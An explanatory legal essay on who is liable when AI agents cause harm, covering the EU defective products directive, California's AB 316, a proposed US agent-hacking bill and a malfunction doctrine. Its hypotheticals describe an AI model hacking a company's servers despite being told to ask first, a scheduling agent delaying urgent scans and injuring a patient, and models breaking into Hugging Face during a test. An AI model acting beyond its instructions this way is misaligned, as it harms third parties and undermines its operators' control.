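EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to put a new directive on defective products into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products put on the market or into service after that date. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly treats software as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects. The European Parliament's summary defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

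A manufacturer can be a company that develops a product, has somebody else make it, or sells it under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the main manufacturer allowed the component into the product and it made the product defective. For the hospital's scheduling agent, the vendor would be the manufacturer and the developer's model would be a component. *EU product liability directive 101 chart* notes that the vendor and developer could be jointly and severally liable. If the component came from a very small software company, the main manufacturer may have agreed by contract not to recover its losses from that company, and would then bear them itself.

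The directive relies heavily on the concept of "manufacturer's control". In the text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer has control when it adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or when it authorises or agrees to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another company.

Under the directive, a manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that arises after the sale, but not if the cause was a software update, a missing update or a substantial modification within its control. So if the vendor retrains the scheduler and it starts to postpone urgent scans, the vendor can't argue that the version it sold was fine. It also can't protect itself by never issuing updates, because the ability to update counts as control. The directive therefore avoids the incentive not to update that English negligence law may create.

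A company can also become a manufacturer by retraining a product. According to DataGuidance, a product that changes substantially through an update or continuous learning counts as newly put on the market. A company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies somebody else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. There is no minimum amount of computing, so a small retraining run could be enough if it made the product much less safe.

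The directive would not help anybody in Alice's case. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data. Z cannot claim because it is a company. Its customers suffered a breach of privacy and purely financial losses, which the directive does not cover on their own. The patient whose illness became harder to treat has a much better claim, because he suffered a physical injury. But he could use the directive only against the companies that made the agent. To sue the hospital for telling the agent to keep the scanner busy, he would need national law on negligence or medical care.

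### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers developers, later trainers, deployers and users. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) describes the law as a simple guardrail that will remain effective as the technology develops.

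The statute removes a defence without creating a new kind of liability. The claimant still has to prove an ordinary case, which in California usually means showing a lack of "ordinary care or skill", the general standard in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. The defendant may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows.

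If Z sued in California, Y could not avoid liability by arguing that the assistant decided on the hack by itself. But Y could still argue, using much the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen the hack, and it could also argue that the developer was more to blame. The statute is most useful against the argument that an AI's decision breaks the causal chain between a company's carelessness and the harm, and it does little for the victim when every party took care.

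### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Alice's case falls into a gap in American hacking law. Dickinson Wright explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal statute Amazon relied on against Perplexity, lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. But the law generally requires intentional access, and neither Alice nor Y intended to enter Z's servers.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, would close part of the gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking would face the CFAA's penalties. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew,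 or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop an operator or developer.

The test for developers is essentially negligence with criminal penalties. The knowledge requirement would be easy to meet, since developers now measure their models' hacking ability before release. The argument would be about whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

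The operator's test is less clear, because the law does not normally call an AI agent reckless. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way." Under that wording, Alice would not be liable, since she told the assistant to ask first. But if a court looked only at whether the agent's conduct was reckless, she might be liable for knowingly running it. Because the bill allows prison sentences, lawmakers should settle which test applies before passing it.

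Another proposal is aimed only at developers. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Neither proposal is law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

A claimant may know that an AI did something terrible but not know what its developer did wrong. For physical products, American law addresses this problem with the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer that a product was defective if the accident was of a kind that usually results from a defect and other causes were not solely responsible. Florida's courts apply a version of it. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that an appeals court there upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang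 that exploded. The EU directive contains a similar presumption for damage caused by an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

Ramakrishnan's jury rule for AI behaviour that resembles a crime would bring this doctrine into negligence law. One advantage is that nobody would have to decide whether a model is a "product". American courts have begun to accept that AI can be one, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead. But Ramakrishnan lists developers' internal use of their models among the gaps in product liability, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no sale.

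Z's case would fit the doctrine well because breaking into a server is a crime when a person does it. Z could put its claim against the developer to a jury without first finding the fault in the training, though the developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful. The wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes for developers would also help Z, because Z and its customers lost only money, and courts are often reluctant to recognise a duty for purely financial loss.

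The doctrine is harder to apply when someone other than the developer has changed the model. If Y had retrained it to finish tasks by any means, the developer would blame the retraining, and the break-in alone would not show who was right. A court could send the claims against both companies to the jury and leave the companies to produce the evidence, since they have the training records and Z does not. The jury might then have to assign percentages of fault, as the Miami jury did, but with much less evidence than that jury, which knew the driver had dropped his phone.
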